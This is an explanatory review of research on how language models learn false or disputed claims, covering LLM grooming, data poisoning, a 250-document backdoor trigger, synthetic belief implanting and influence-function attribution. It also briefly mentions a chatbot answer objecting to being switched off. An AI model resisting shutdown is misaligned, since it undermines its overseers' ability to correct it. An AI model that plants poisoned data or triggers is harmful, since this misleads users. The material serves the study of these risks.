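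A smaller experiment could at least separate the two origins by prompting a model with passages from the 1950s articles and, separately, with the opening of a modern methods section, such as "we examined the surface of the fibres by". Only the old passages should lead the model to repeat a memorised faulty scan. If it produces the phrase only after the old text, it probably learned it from the scan. If it also produces the phrase after the modern text, it probably learned it from the recent papers and might pass the error on to someone writing another one.

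Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" and suggest that it may now be permanent. But they don't report asking any model what vegetative electron microscopy is, and completing a garbled passage is a much milder failure than recommending the technique to a chemist. It also isn't certain that AI spread the phrase. The 2017 and 2019 papers predate GPT-3, and the one on waste water matches a Telegram advertisement that offered authorship for sale, so ordinary copying between fraudulent papers may explain much of the rise.

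### The Pravda network

Unlike a scanning error, the Pravda network, a large group of websites with links to the Kremlin, is said to spread falsehoods deliberately. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It suggested that Russia was flooding the web with falsehoods so that AI systems would absorb them in training or through search. This tactic has become known as LLM grooming.

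*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* published later in 2025, disputes this. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

For their own test on 22 April 2025, they wrote 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that reputable media had often debunked, and five closely followed very specific stories on Pravda sites, including some about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They put each question to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, then scored all $13 \times 4 \times 2 \times 4 = 416$ answers by hand.

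Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim, and 34, or 8%, linked to a Pravda site. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims included such a link, compared with 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's five questions and 20 of the 160 answers to the five obscure ones. The researchers find little evidence of grooming and conclude that chatbots cite the network when nothing better is available, a gap known in research on search engines as a data void.

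The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap between 5% and 33%. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would be $21/160$, or 13%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the chatbots, the date, NewsGuard's remaining questions or the scoring. Without NewsGuard's full materials, nobody outside the company can tell which mattered most.

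The low averages also hide large differences between products. Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, accounting for 14 of the 21 cases. Nearly all of the Pravda links came from Copilot. It gave 80 answers to the ten narrower questions, so if all 34 links were Copilot's, it cited the network in over 40% of those answers. The 8% average therefore probably understates how often a Copilot user with an unusual question about Ukraine would see the network cited. Most of the answers that cited the network treated the claims with some caution, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified it as a source of disinformation.

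### Grooming or data voids?

Only four of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda link as support. The falsehoods in the other 17 came from somewhere else, and counting links can't show where. The source might have been another website, the model's weights or the question itself, since each question was built around a false claim that a compliant model may repeat. The researchers think the models are unlikely to have invented the falsehoods, because several chatbots gave the same false answers and none made up web addresses. But a leading question could also produce the same answer from several chatbots.

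This gap matters for the dispute because grooming through training data would leave no link. The team used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots and did not compare answers with search on and off. Their study therefore provides evidence about what Copilot retrieved, but almost none about what any model had stored.

The researchers also assume that successful grooming would produce Pravda links for broad and narrow questions alike. NewsGuard could answer that a sensible propagandist would target narrow topics, where a few dozen pages can make up most of what there is to find. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose, so the grooming and data-void explanations overlap. When a network invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia and no reliable outlet thinks it worth a reply, the result is a data void. The study does undermine the more alarming idea that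 sheer volume has shifted chatbots' answers on subjects that reliable outlets cover well.

The small sample limits both conclusions. There were only 13 questions, so choosing a few different ones could easily have changed the 5% figure, even though each question was asked 32 times. The repetition does show how reliable a single answer is. Between repeated runs, three of the chatbots differed in only 3% to 4% of cases on whether they supported a falsehood, but Gemini differed in 17%. The change in ChatGPT's answers about bixonimania within a few days may have been no more than this kind of variation.

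### How scarcity helps

Four pages were enough for bixonimania, while a network with an enormous output had little success on familiar subjects. Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. If a search draws at random from $b$ bad pages and $g$ good ones, the bad share of the results is on average

$$\frac{b}{b+g}.$$

Suppose that propagandists publish 10,000 pages about a war and reliable outlets publish 990,000. Propaganda then makes up 1% of the pages. If another topic has four unreliable pages and no reliable ones, the unreliable share is 100%. Search engines favour reputable sites, which reduces the unreliable share of results below 1% for the war but leaves it at 100% for the other topic.

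A void can close quickly. By the same formula, 36 good pages would bring the bad share for bixonimania down to 10%, and the news coverage of April 2026 probably supplied that many within days. The Harvard study recommends that search companies work with news organisations to fill voids before propagandists do, and that they pass their existing warnings about thin results on to the chatbots that use those results. Warnings look more promising for a case like bixonimania, because news organisations can't debunk an invented disease before its name exists.

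Scarcity affects a model's weights differently. Few other sentences in a training corpus begin the same way as a garbled passage from the 1950s, so a model can learn the wrong continuation even though the web contains countless correct descriptions of electron microscopes. Those descriptions don't help much if they don't resemble the passage. Controlled training experiments are needed to measure how many bad documents it takes to teach a model a false claim when similar sentences in the corpus end differently.

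New pages also take time to affect a model's weights. A search for "vegetative electron microscopy" today probably returns mostly pages about the mistake, and a chatbot that reads them can explain it. But GPT-4o was still completing the phrase in 2025, more than two years after the first comment on PubPeer. A similar test would be easy to run for bixonimania. A model whose training data ends between November 2024 and March 2026 could have learned from the blog posts, both fake papers and the *Cureus* article, but not from the *Nature* report. Asking it about the disease with search switched off would show whether it had learned the hoax in training. None of the published accounts mentions anyone trying this.

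## What a model learns when its training documents disagree or debunk a claim

For almost two years, hardly anything on the web contradicted the pages about bixonimania. Most disputed figures are challenged more often, by pages that give a different number or quote the figure to attack it. Outsiders can't see or change a commercial model's training text, so they can't study how the model learns from such a mixture. Researchers therefore train smaller models on text they control, so that they know exactly how many documents assert, contradict or debunk a claim.

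### Random errors and a single false rule

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule, much as a pupil might drop the minus sign every time.

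Researchers usually score such a model by checking whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs. But a model with no preference for the truth could do just as well by reproducing frequencies. It would give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divide the other 0.5 among all the errors that might have occurred. With 12 possible errors, each would get about 0.04, so the correct solution would have the higher probability in every comparison.

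Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution $c$ with all the wrong solutions $w_i$ that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c) + \sum_i P(w_i)}.$$

A model that reproduces frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible. The 86-million-weight model scored 59.0% against random errors, a real but modest preference for the truth, and three smaller models showed no preference. When the errors consistently followed the single false rule, the 86-million-weight model showed no preference for the truth either, scoring 48.8%, or 49.3% when only solutions of equal length were compared.

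Krestnikov first explained the preference by compression. Random errors have to be memorised one by one, while a rule takes little capacity to store, so training should favour whichever system of answers is simpler. The revised paper withdraws this as a finding, because the two experiments meant to support it had mostly measured how probability was split among wrong answers. For example, when the errors followed two false rules at random instead of one, success in the paired test rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share stayed at 48%.

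The splitting still matters to someone using the model, because a system usually gives one answer. A correct answer can be chosen simply because the wrong ones differ from each other. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-weight models write out solutions to 500 problems, always taking the most probable next piece of text, the model trained on random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained on the false rule got 35.5%.

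Models still preferred correct solutions when random errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for every correct solution, models gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency. Extra copies have a much larger effect when the errors all follow a single false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%.

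The pattern also appeared in ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently (every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo"), then trained models on an equal mix of original and altered text. The models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, slightly below chance.

One false rule did worse than the others. It changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct, and the correct solution scored 55.6% against it. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so "consistent errors go unfiltered" describes most of these experiments but is not a general law.

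### A table whose errors lean the same way

None of these experiments involved training a model on a disputed table, so applying their results to the national IQ figures is an inference. If Lynn's critics are right, his errors are systematic, mostly lowering the African figures, and every copy of the tables repeats them.

The corrections vary more than the errors. Wicherts and colleagues alone report average IQs for sub-Saharan Africa ranging from about 76 to 82, and many critics refuse to give any number. Krestnikov's main setting was the reverse, with one correct answer and many different errors.

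Suppose 100 pages give an average IQ for the invented country of Veltria. Forty copy the disputed 84, and the other 60 report better estimates, with ten pages each for 92, 93, 94, 95, 96 and 97. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives 84 a probability of 0.4 and each of the other numbers 0.1. If it outputs the most probable number, it answers 84, even though most pages give a higher number and the average of all 100 is about 90.

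A further experiment suggests that predictable errors are especially hard to filter out. Krestnikov kept the same set of possible errors but let the last digit of a number in the problem determine which one appeared in training. In a model with 474 million weights, the correct solution's share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the error was random. An error that is larger for poorer countries would be predictable in a similar way, since a model can learn from other text which countries are poor. The correct solution was still more likely than the particular wrong one used in training, with 65.1% of their combined probability. The lower share might also reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a tendency to reproduce the errors.

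The comparison with Lynn's tables is imperfect in other ways too. A model could not derive a figure such as 45.07 for Sierra Leone from a learned rule, so it would have to memorise it. The editions of the tables also disagree with one another, so probability is split between different figures on the disputed side as well.

### When the model already has the right answer

Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, but developers often update an existing model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) did this in *Layer of Truth* with four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. They paired each of 52 well-known facts with a plausible falsehood, for example that the fastest animal is the tiger rather than the cheetah. The new training text presented these claims in the style of news, forums, encyclopaedias and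 academic writing, and the false version made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the statements.

When the false version made up 10% of the new text, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when it made up half the text, and to over 55% when it made up 90% or more, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Between a quarter and a third of the answers usually matched neither version, partly because the models sometimes didn't follow the requested format. If that share is 30%, the false version made up about 10% of the remaining answers when it was 10% of the text, and about 43% when it was half. So the models' answers roughly followed the proportions in the new text, despite what they had learned before.

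The models also didn't become noticeably more hesitant when their training text disagreed. Wrong answers replaced right ones, while the share of unmatched answers stayed about the same or fell slightly at the highest doses. Common, concrete facts changed more easily than specialised or time-specific ones. But the new text consisted entirely of statements about these facts, whereas a real update would also contain millions of unrelated pages and wouldn't normally repeat a falsehood this often.

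### Training on documents that flag a claim as false

A page that debunks a number also repeats it. To find out what a model learns from such pages, researchers use synthetic document finetuning, which teaches a model a chosen claim by training it further on machine-written documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) starts with a description of a world in which the claim is true, such as one where people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for each, and writes and revises the documents. In the main experiments, the team trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

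Afterwards, the researchers ask the model questions whose answers depend on the claim, and a second model judges each reply. The belief rate is the share of replies that treat the claim as true. "Belief" here describes only how the model answers, not how well those answers hold up under pressure.

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false. The models' rate of belief in the claim still rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without the flags, it rose to 92.4%, only 3.8 points higher.

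Slocum and colleagues had already found something similar. They began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and had been inserted to make models believe something false. A second version also summarised the claim and identified its untrue parts, and a third said that the document was fake and came from "Makebelievistan". None of these notices made much difference for plausible claims. They helped only with blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

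When the researchers showed the models the documents and asked whether they could be trusted, the models easily found the warnings and said the documents were false. Apparently, the models either did not use this ability during training or learned the claim despite it.

The training objective may explain this. If a document contains one warning and then thirty sentences that assume cakes bake at 450°F, the model is trained to predict all of them. It could learn that cakes bake at 450°F in documents with this warning, or that cakes bake at 450°F in general. Both predict the training documents equally well, and the ordinary web pages in the mix rarely mention oven temperatures, so almost nothing penalises the second, simpler generalisation. This explanation is an inference, but it fits how little the wording of the warnings mattered.

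An instruction to pretend did work when the team trained the model on conversations instead of documents. They told the model that the facts were false and instructed it to pretend they were true. Without the instruction, the model no longer answered as if the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document, though it did block the blatant falsehoods. The method would be hard to use on web text because a developer would first have to identify the false pages, and could then leave them out instead.

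### What a correction puts in place of the claim

Unlike a warning, a good correction replaces the false account with a better one. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested corrected text using real Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced some form of legal action, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

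Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs per condition. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings on the fires. Models trained on the misleading posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. These numbers are small, and the three runs with misleading posts varied (5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers), but the difference from the flagged documents is large. What the body of the text asserts seems to matter much more than whether a warning is attached.

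The wording of the posts mattered separately from the number. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu used specially written passages that paired each count, 24 or 183, with either "charged" or "arrested for arson". The arrest wording led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers when the count was 24, the correct number, and in 67% when it was 183. The charge wording led to none with either count. A model can therefore still repeat the misleading story after a correction that changes only a number.

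This suggests that an article explaining how a compiler chose the samples behind a disputed IQ figure would teach a model something different from a copy of the table with a warning label. The bushfire experiment doesn't establish this, because the police had a clear alternative to offer and researchers on national IQ don't.

### Reading a claim and learning it

A model that reads a claim in its prompt can also see where the claim came from. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. When its answers agreed with the fact, the model almost always cited the instructions as the source. Models that had learned a fact from 10,000 synthetic documents usually presented it as their own knowledge.

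This difference depends partly on training. Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by a statement of the fact in a special field, to teach it to treat any fact in that field as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it had never seen in training, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the field rose from 9% to 65% with 100 training facts and to 86% with 10,000. So a developer can't assume that a model's answers will always identify the source of a fact.

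A warning is much more useful on a page that a system retrieves than on one it trains on. Gracia's larger models almost always chose the corrected law when a label identified it. Schuster and colleagues found that their models favoured credible sources in a prompt, even when the models could decline to answer. They also finetuned models to stop counting repetitions of a claim as extra evidence while still preferring better sources, but they don't know whether this works outside their artificial setting.

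### Does the same happen in pretraining?

These finetuning experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a debunking page in an ordinary training corpus. The finetuning set contains thousands of documents that describe the false claim in detail and few or none that contradict it. Pretraining data also includes pages with the correct account, which should make the false claim less probable to the model, by the same logic as in Churina and colleagues' experiment.

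Pretraining also has the disadvantage that a claim and its criticism are often in different documents. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that models often don't see several documents together during training, let alone several on the same subject. A flagged document at least puts the warning beside the claim. If a blog copies Lynn's table and a journal article criticises the table, the model may process them weeks apart and has to connect them through its weights.

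A large corpus, however, gives a model far more chances to learn what criticism means. It contains corrections, retractions and arguments on every subject, and in some of them the rest of the text confirms that the critic was right. The finetuning results don't make clear whether this teaches a model to discount later claims that carry similar warnings. The best evidence that it might comes from experiments with artificial labels.

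### Labels with a track record

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) tests whether a model can learn from experience which sources to rely on. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They then provided the model with short definitions linking each alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random six-character strings with no meaning the model could have learned in pretraining.

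In the first stage of training, the model also saw questions and answers about the aliases. For aliases with the first tag, the answers matched the definition. For example, if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". For aliases with the second tag, the answers matched a different person. The first tag therefore marked a reliable source and the second an unreliable one, although nothing in the text stated this.

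The second stage introduced new aliases, with definitions but no questions. This time the definitions were correct whichever tag they had. The team then asked about the new aliases and counted how often the model's answer exactly matched an acceptable one. Accuracy was higher for aliases with the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions with different tags and aliases. The model, Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, had learned to learn more from definitions with the reliable tag than from those with the other tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training produced it without a procedure designed for it.

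The experiments also varied how well the tags predicted reliability. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When it was right 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on whether a given definition agreed with the answers. At least in this setting, the model could therefore accept occasional errors from a mostly reliable source.

The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, and it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights. When the team asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases whose definitions had a completely new tag than on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The team couldn't explain this result. The model also learned the unreliable definitions to some extent, even though they made its predictions slightly worse.

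One proposed explanation concerns the direction in which each text pushes the weights. Let $g_d$ be the change that training on a definition would make, and $g_q$ the change from a matching question and answer. The team measured how far the two point the same way by

$$\frac{g_d \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_d \rVert\,\lVert g_q \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The value was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, even for aliases that the model had not yet trained on. Learning such a definition therefore also moved the model towards the right answers. Why training brings this about is still unknown.

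Plain negation also had only a partial effect in a side experiment, where the definitions used "is" and "is not" instead of random tags and the model skipped the first stage. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on the name behind an alias, but not when tested on facts such as the country where the person had lived.

The random tags worked even though they had no meaning, while the clear warnings in *Believe It or Not* mostly failed. This is probably because the first stage of training penalized ignoring the tags. A model that relied on text with the unreliable tag predicted the answers less accurately, so training pushed it to treat the two sources differently. Ignoring Slocum and colleagues' warnings carried no such penalty. If this is right, a warning affects what a model learns only to the extent that other text in the corpus has confirmed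 similar warnings.

Retraction notices would then have little influence. Papers that cite retracted work rarely mention the retraction, so the notice seldom helps a model predict other text.

A source's track record also measures how well it agrees with other text, not whether it is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could therefore look well supported. Copies of a disputed table agree with one another perfectly, so a model might learn to treat them as reliable.

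Krasheninnikov and colleagues used artificial data in their original experiments and did not test the kind of text that large models learn from, which they left to future work. Later work has left the question open. The team mentions related experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a fixed string at the start of useful documents helped a model answer questions about them. Other researchers have trained models with web addresses as labels.

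### How small a dose is enough?

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added machine-written medical misinformation to The Pile, a public training corpus. They found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, the short pieces into which models divide text, made a model more likely to produce harmful medical statements. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the details for vaccines. One million false tokens out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The articles averaged about 600 tokens, so the arithmetic is roughly right:

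$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 600}{100{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0012\%.$$

The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* says the harmful completions came in response to "adversarial prompts". This is misleading, because the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* lists only short openings for the model to continue, such as a vaccine's name followed by "safety", "risks" or "dangers". None is designed to trick the model, but several steer it toward writing about harms, so the results can't show how often an ordinary question would get a harmful answer. The models were also small, with 1.3 or 4 billion weights, and had no post-training to make them more careful.

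Alber and colleagues then gave the models standard tests, including questions from American and Indian medical exams, questions about research abstracts and two general language tests. The corrupted models did as well as the clean ones. This isn't very surprising, because the false articles concerned a limited set of medical terms and the exams cover all of medicine. One test, on clinical knowledge, has 272 questions, so if the misinformation changed one answer, the score would move by 0.4 percentage points, too little to notice. Models this small probably guess the answers to many exam questions anyway, and misinformation would have little effect on those.

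The false capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments were just as hard to detect. The researchers trained one model on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and another on the same number of true statements, then compared both with the original model on a general test of 14,042 questions. The model trained on false statements scored 4.4 percentage points below the original, but only 0.3 points below the model trained on true ones. The extra training alone explained almost all of the drop, so a developer who saw it would have no reason to suspect false facts.

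The number of documents it takes to teach a model a falsehood depends on what the falsehood competes with in the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger that made a model malfunction, while 100 were not. The number was the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

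The 250-page result involved a trigger, an unusual sequence of characters that hardly any other document contains, so extra clean text offers no competing continuation. A trigger is more like "bixonimania" or the garbled phrase about electron microscopes than a fact such as the capital of France. The result therefore does not show that 250 pages can change any fact. For a claim that other pages contradict, Churina and colleagues' results suggest that the proportion of false statements on that subject matters. The size of the whole corpus may matter little in either case.

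Tian and Rizoiu used more false statements for well-known facts. After 500 false statements about each country's capital, two small models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each. After 1,000, they favoured the false one every time, and six other models, the largest with 48 billion weights, did so in at least 95.8% of cases. The false capitals had much less influence on indirect tasks. In a guessing game based on the models' answers to yes-or-no questions, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. A high belief rate on direct questions can therefore overstate how much a falsehood affects a model's other answers.

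These doses can't be applied directly to an IQ table, because a country's average IQ is more contested than a made-up trigger and less well established than the capital of France. The experiments also added false text during brief extra training or to corpora far smaller than those of current commercial models.

A model may also stop reproducing an exact number while retaining its approximate size. Tian and Rizoiu repeatedly asked the models trained on the misleading bushfire posts how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires. Partway through training, 22 of 48 replies gave 183. By the end, only 3 did. The researchers also checked each reply against two thresholds, 50 and 100, both well above the true count of 24. Of the 96 checks, the number with wrong results rose from 78 to 86. The posts account for only part of this, since models trained on neutral text got 68 wrong,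 often by answering 133. A search for "183" in the final replies would have missed most of the errors.

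## Tracing an answer back to training documents

In the experiments on conflicting and debunked text, researchers chose the documents and then looked at the answers. Someone who finds a disputed figure in a chatbot's answer has to work backward to find the documents behind it among billions of others. Methods that try to do this are called training data attribution. The search for the source of "vegetative electron microscopy" was an informal attempt at it and ended in a best guess about one archive.

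The formal methods assess how an answer would change if a given document had been absent from training. Retraining without the document would show this, but testing every passage in a corpus of 365 million would take 365 million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced them in a 1974 paper. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

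### The influence function, step by step

Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's weights, and let $L(z, \theta)$ be the penalty on document $z$, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually occur. Training on $n$ documents looks for the weights with the lowest average penalty:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Adding $\varepsilon L(z, \theta)$ to that average gives one document $z$ some extra importance $\varepsilon$. The best weights then shift slightly, to $\theta^*(\varepsilon)$. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels the document's share of the average, which is the same as deleting the document.

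At the lowest point, the slope is zero in every direction:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i, \theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

The symbol $\nabla L$ is the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the penalty rises as that weight increases. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

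$$H \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how the average penalty curves around the trained weights. Its inverse converts the document's push on the weights into a change in their values. The weights move far in directions where the average penalty is almost flat, and hardly at all where it rises steeply.

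The last step connects that movement to the answer. If $L(q, \theta)$ is the penalty on answer $q$, the chain rule multiplies the movement by the answer's gradient, and $\varepsilon = -1/n$ makes it a deletion:

$$L(q, \theta^*_{-z}) - L(q, \theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(q, \theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

A positive result means that deleting the document would make the answer less probable, so the document supported the answer. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation in an appendix.

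### A toy example with five values

A toy model with a single weight $\theta$ learns the average of five reported values: 68, 70, 70, 80 and 82. It therefore answers 74. With the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the gradient for a value $z$ is $74 - z$ and the Hessian is 1. Because the answer is the weight itself, the formula for the change after deleting $z$ is $(74 - z)/5$.

| Deleted | True new answer | Formula's estimate |
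|---|---|---|
| 82 | 72 | 72.4 |
| One copy of 70 | 75 | 74.8 |
| Both copies of 70 | 76.67 | 75.6 |

The estimates have the right direction but are too small, because the formula doesn't account for each remaining value counting for more after a deletion. This error is negligible for a single document among billions but can be large for a group of copies. Deleting both 70s changes the answer by 2.67, while their two scores add up to only 1.6.

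The gap widens with the number of copies. If 9,000 pages give Veltria's average IQ as 84 and 1,000 pages give 97, the toy model answers 85.3. Deleting one of the 9,000 pages raises the answer by about 0.0001. Deleting all of them raises it by 11.7, to 97. The formula's scores for those 9,000 pages add up to 1.17, a tenth of the true effect. A figure copied across thousands of pages can therefore have a large effect on the answer even though each page scores near zero, and adding up the scores does not give the total effect.

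Language models show the same pattern, although they learn probabilities rather than averages. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* by training 1,000 copies of a small language model, each on a random half of 1,500 questions with answers. They then compared the copies trained on a given record with those that were not. For 100 of the questions, they included five records that differed by only one word or part of a word.

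Leaving a unique record out of training raised the model's penalty on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. The models had still memorised the duplicated records better. When asked the question, they reproduced those answers about five times as closely as the unique ones, by a standard measure of overlapping text.

The experiment also suggests a way to detect duplicates. The most influential training example had nine times the influence of the next one when the record was unique, but only 1.3 times when it was duplicated. If the top-ranked examples have nearly equal influence, an investigator should suspect copies and look at them as a group.

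### Approximations for large models

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, which no computer can store, let alone invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made influence calculations possible for models with up to 52 billion weights, up from the previous record of 300 million for an image model.

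The derivation of influence functions assumes that training ends at a single lowest point of the loss, but real training stops earlier, and many different settings of the weights may be equally good. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse. Grosse's team first replaced it with a simpler matrix that always has one, the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ plus a damping term $\lambda I$. This changed what they were estimating to how the model would respond if one document counted slightly more in training, while a penalty kept the model close to its present outputs and weights. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions have poorly predicted the effect of actually deleting training data in neural networks, and they checked their estimates against this penalized response instead.

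The researchers then made the table smaller with a method called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the model separately and builds the layer's table from two much smaller ones. They also left out all weights except those in one type of layer. They searched only a fraction of the training corpus, so they probably missed documents more influential than any they found. They studied pretrained models, whereas the public mostly uses models that have also had post-training.

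Even so, some of the results bear on disputed figures. Influence was spread over many documents, so typical answers did not seem to come from memorising a handful. For larger models, the most influential documents were related to the answer in meaning rather than wording. In one answer, a chatbot objected to being switched off. The most influential documents for a model with 810 million weights shared only words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential document was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew.

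Word order also mattered more than expected. A document had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. This suggests that a page with "Sierra Leone: 45.07" could influence an answer about Sierra Leone, while one with "45.07 is the figure for Sierra Leone" would have little influence. Most tables put the country first, so they could influence such answers.

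Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed the approximations, uncertainty about whether finetuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in a model's weights does not necessarily change its behaviour.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) uses influence functions to estimate which documents most affected the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, searching 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining text. For arithmetic-like questions of the same type, the same documents tended to be influential, often because they demonstrated the procedure. Each factual question depended on a mostly separate set of documents. If that holds for national statistics, the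 pages that influence a model's figure for Kenya would differ from those that influence its figure for Pakistan, except where one page contains a table covering both countries.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that move an answer

All these searches covered only samples of the training text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes the first search of a full corpus for a model with 8 billion weights. The corpus, a cleaned collection of English web pages called C4, has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages.

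TrackStar compresses the gradient of every passage into 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. It then scales all gradients to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages dominate the results. It also gives less weight to the parts of the gradient that all the test questions have in common. The compressed gradients fill 87 terabytes, but TrackStar computes them only once and can reuse them for each new question.

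The team compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They tested both on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, and used an automatic checker to judge whether each passage stated the fact. BM25 ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, and TrackStar did for 51.5%.

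The order reversed when the team measured how much the passages affected the model. They trained the finished model for one more step on a passage from the top ten and recorded how much more probable the answer became. The average increase was 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even those known to state the fact had less effect than TrackStar's choices (0.52% against 0.90%).

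This test probably favours influence methods, because their scores estimate roughly the effect of one extra training step. It also measures the effect of seeing a passage again at the end of training, when the model may have already learned all it could from plain statements of the fact. Training the model without the passage from the start could have a different effect, but Chang and colleagues did not try this because retraining at that scale costs too much.

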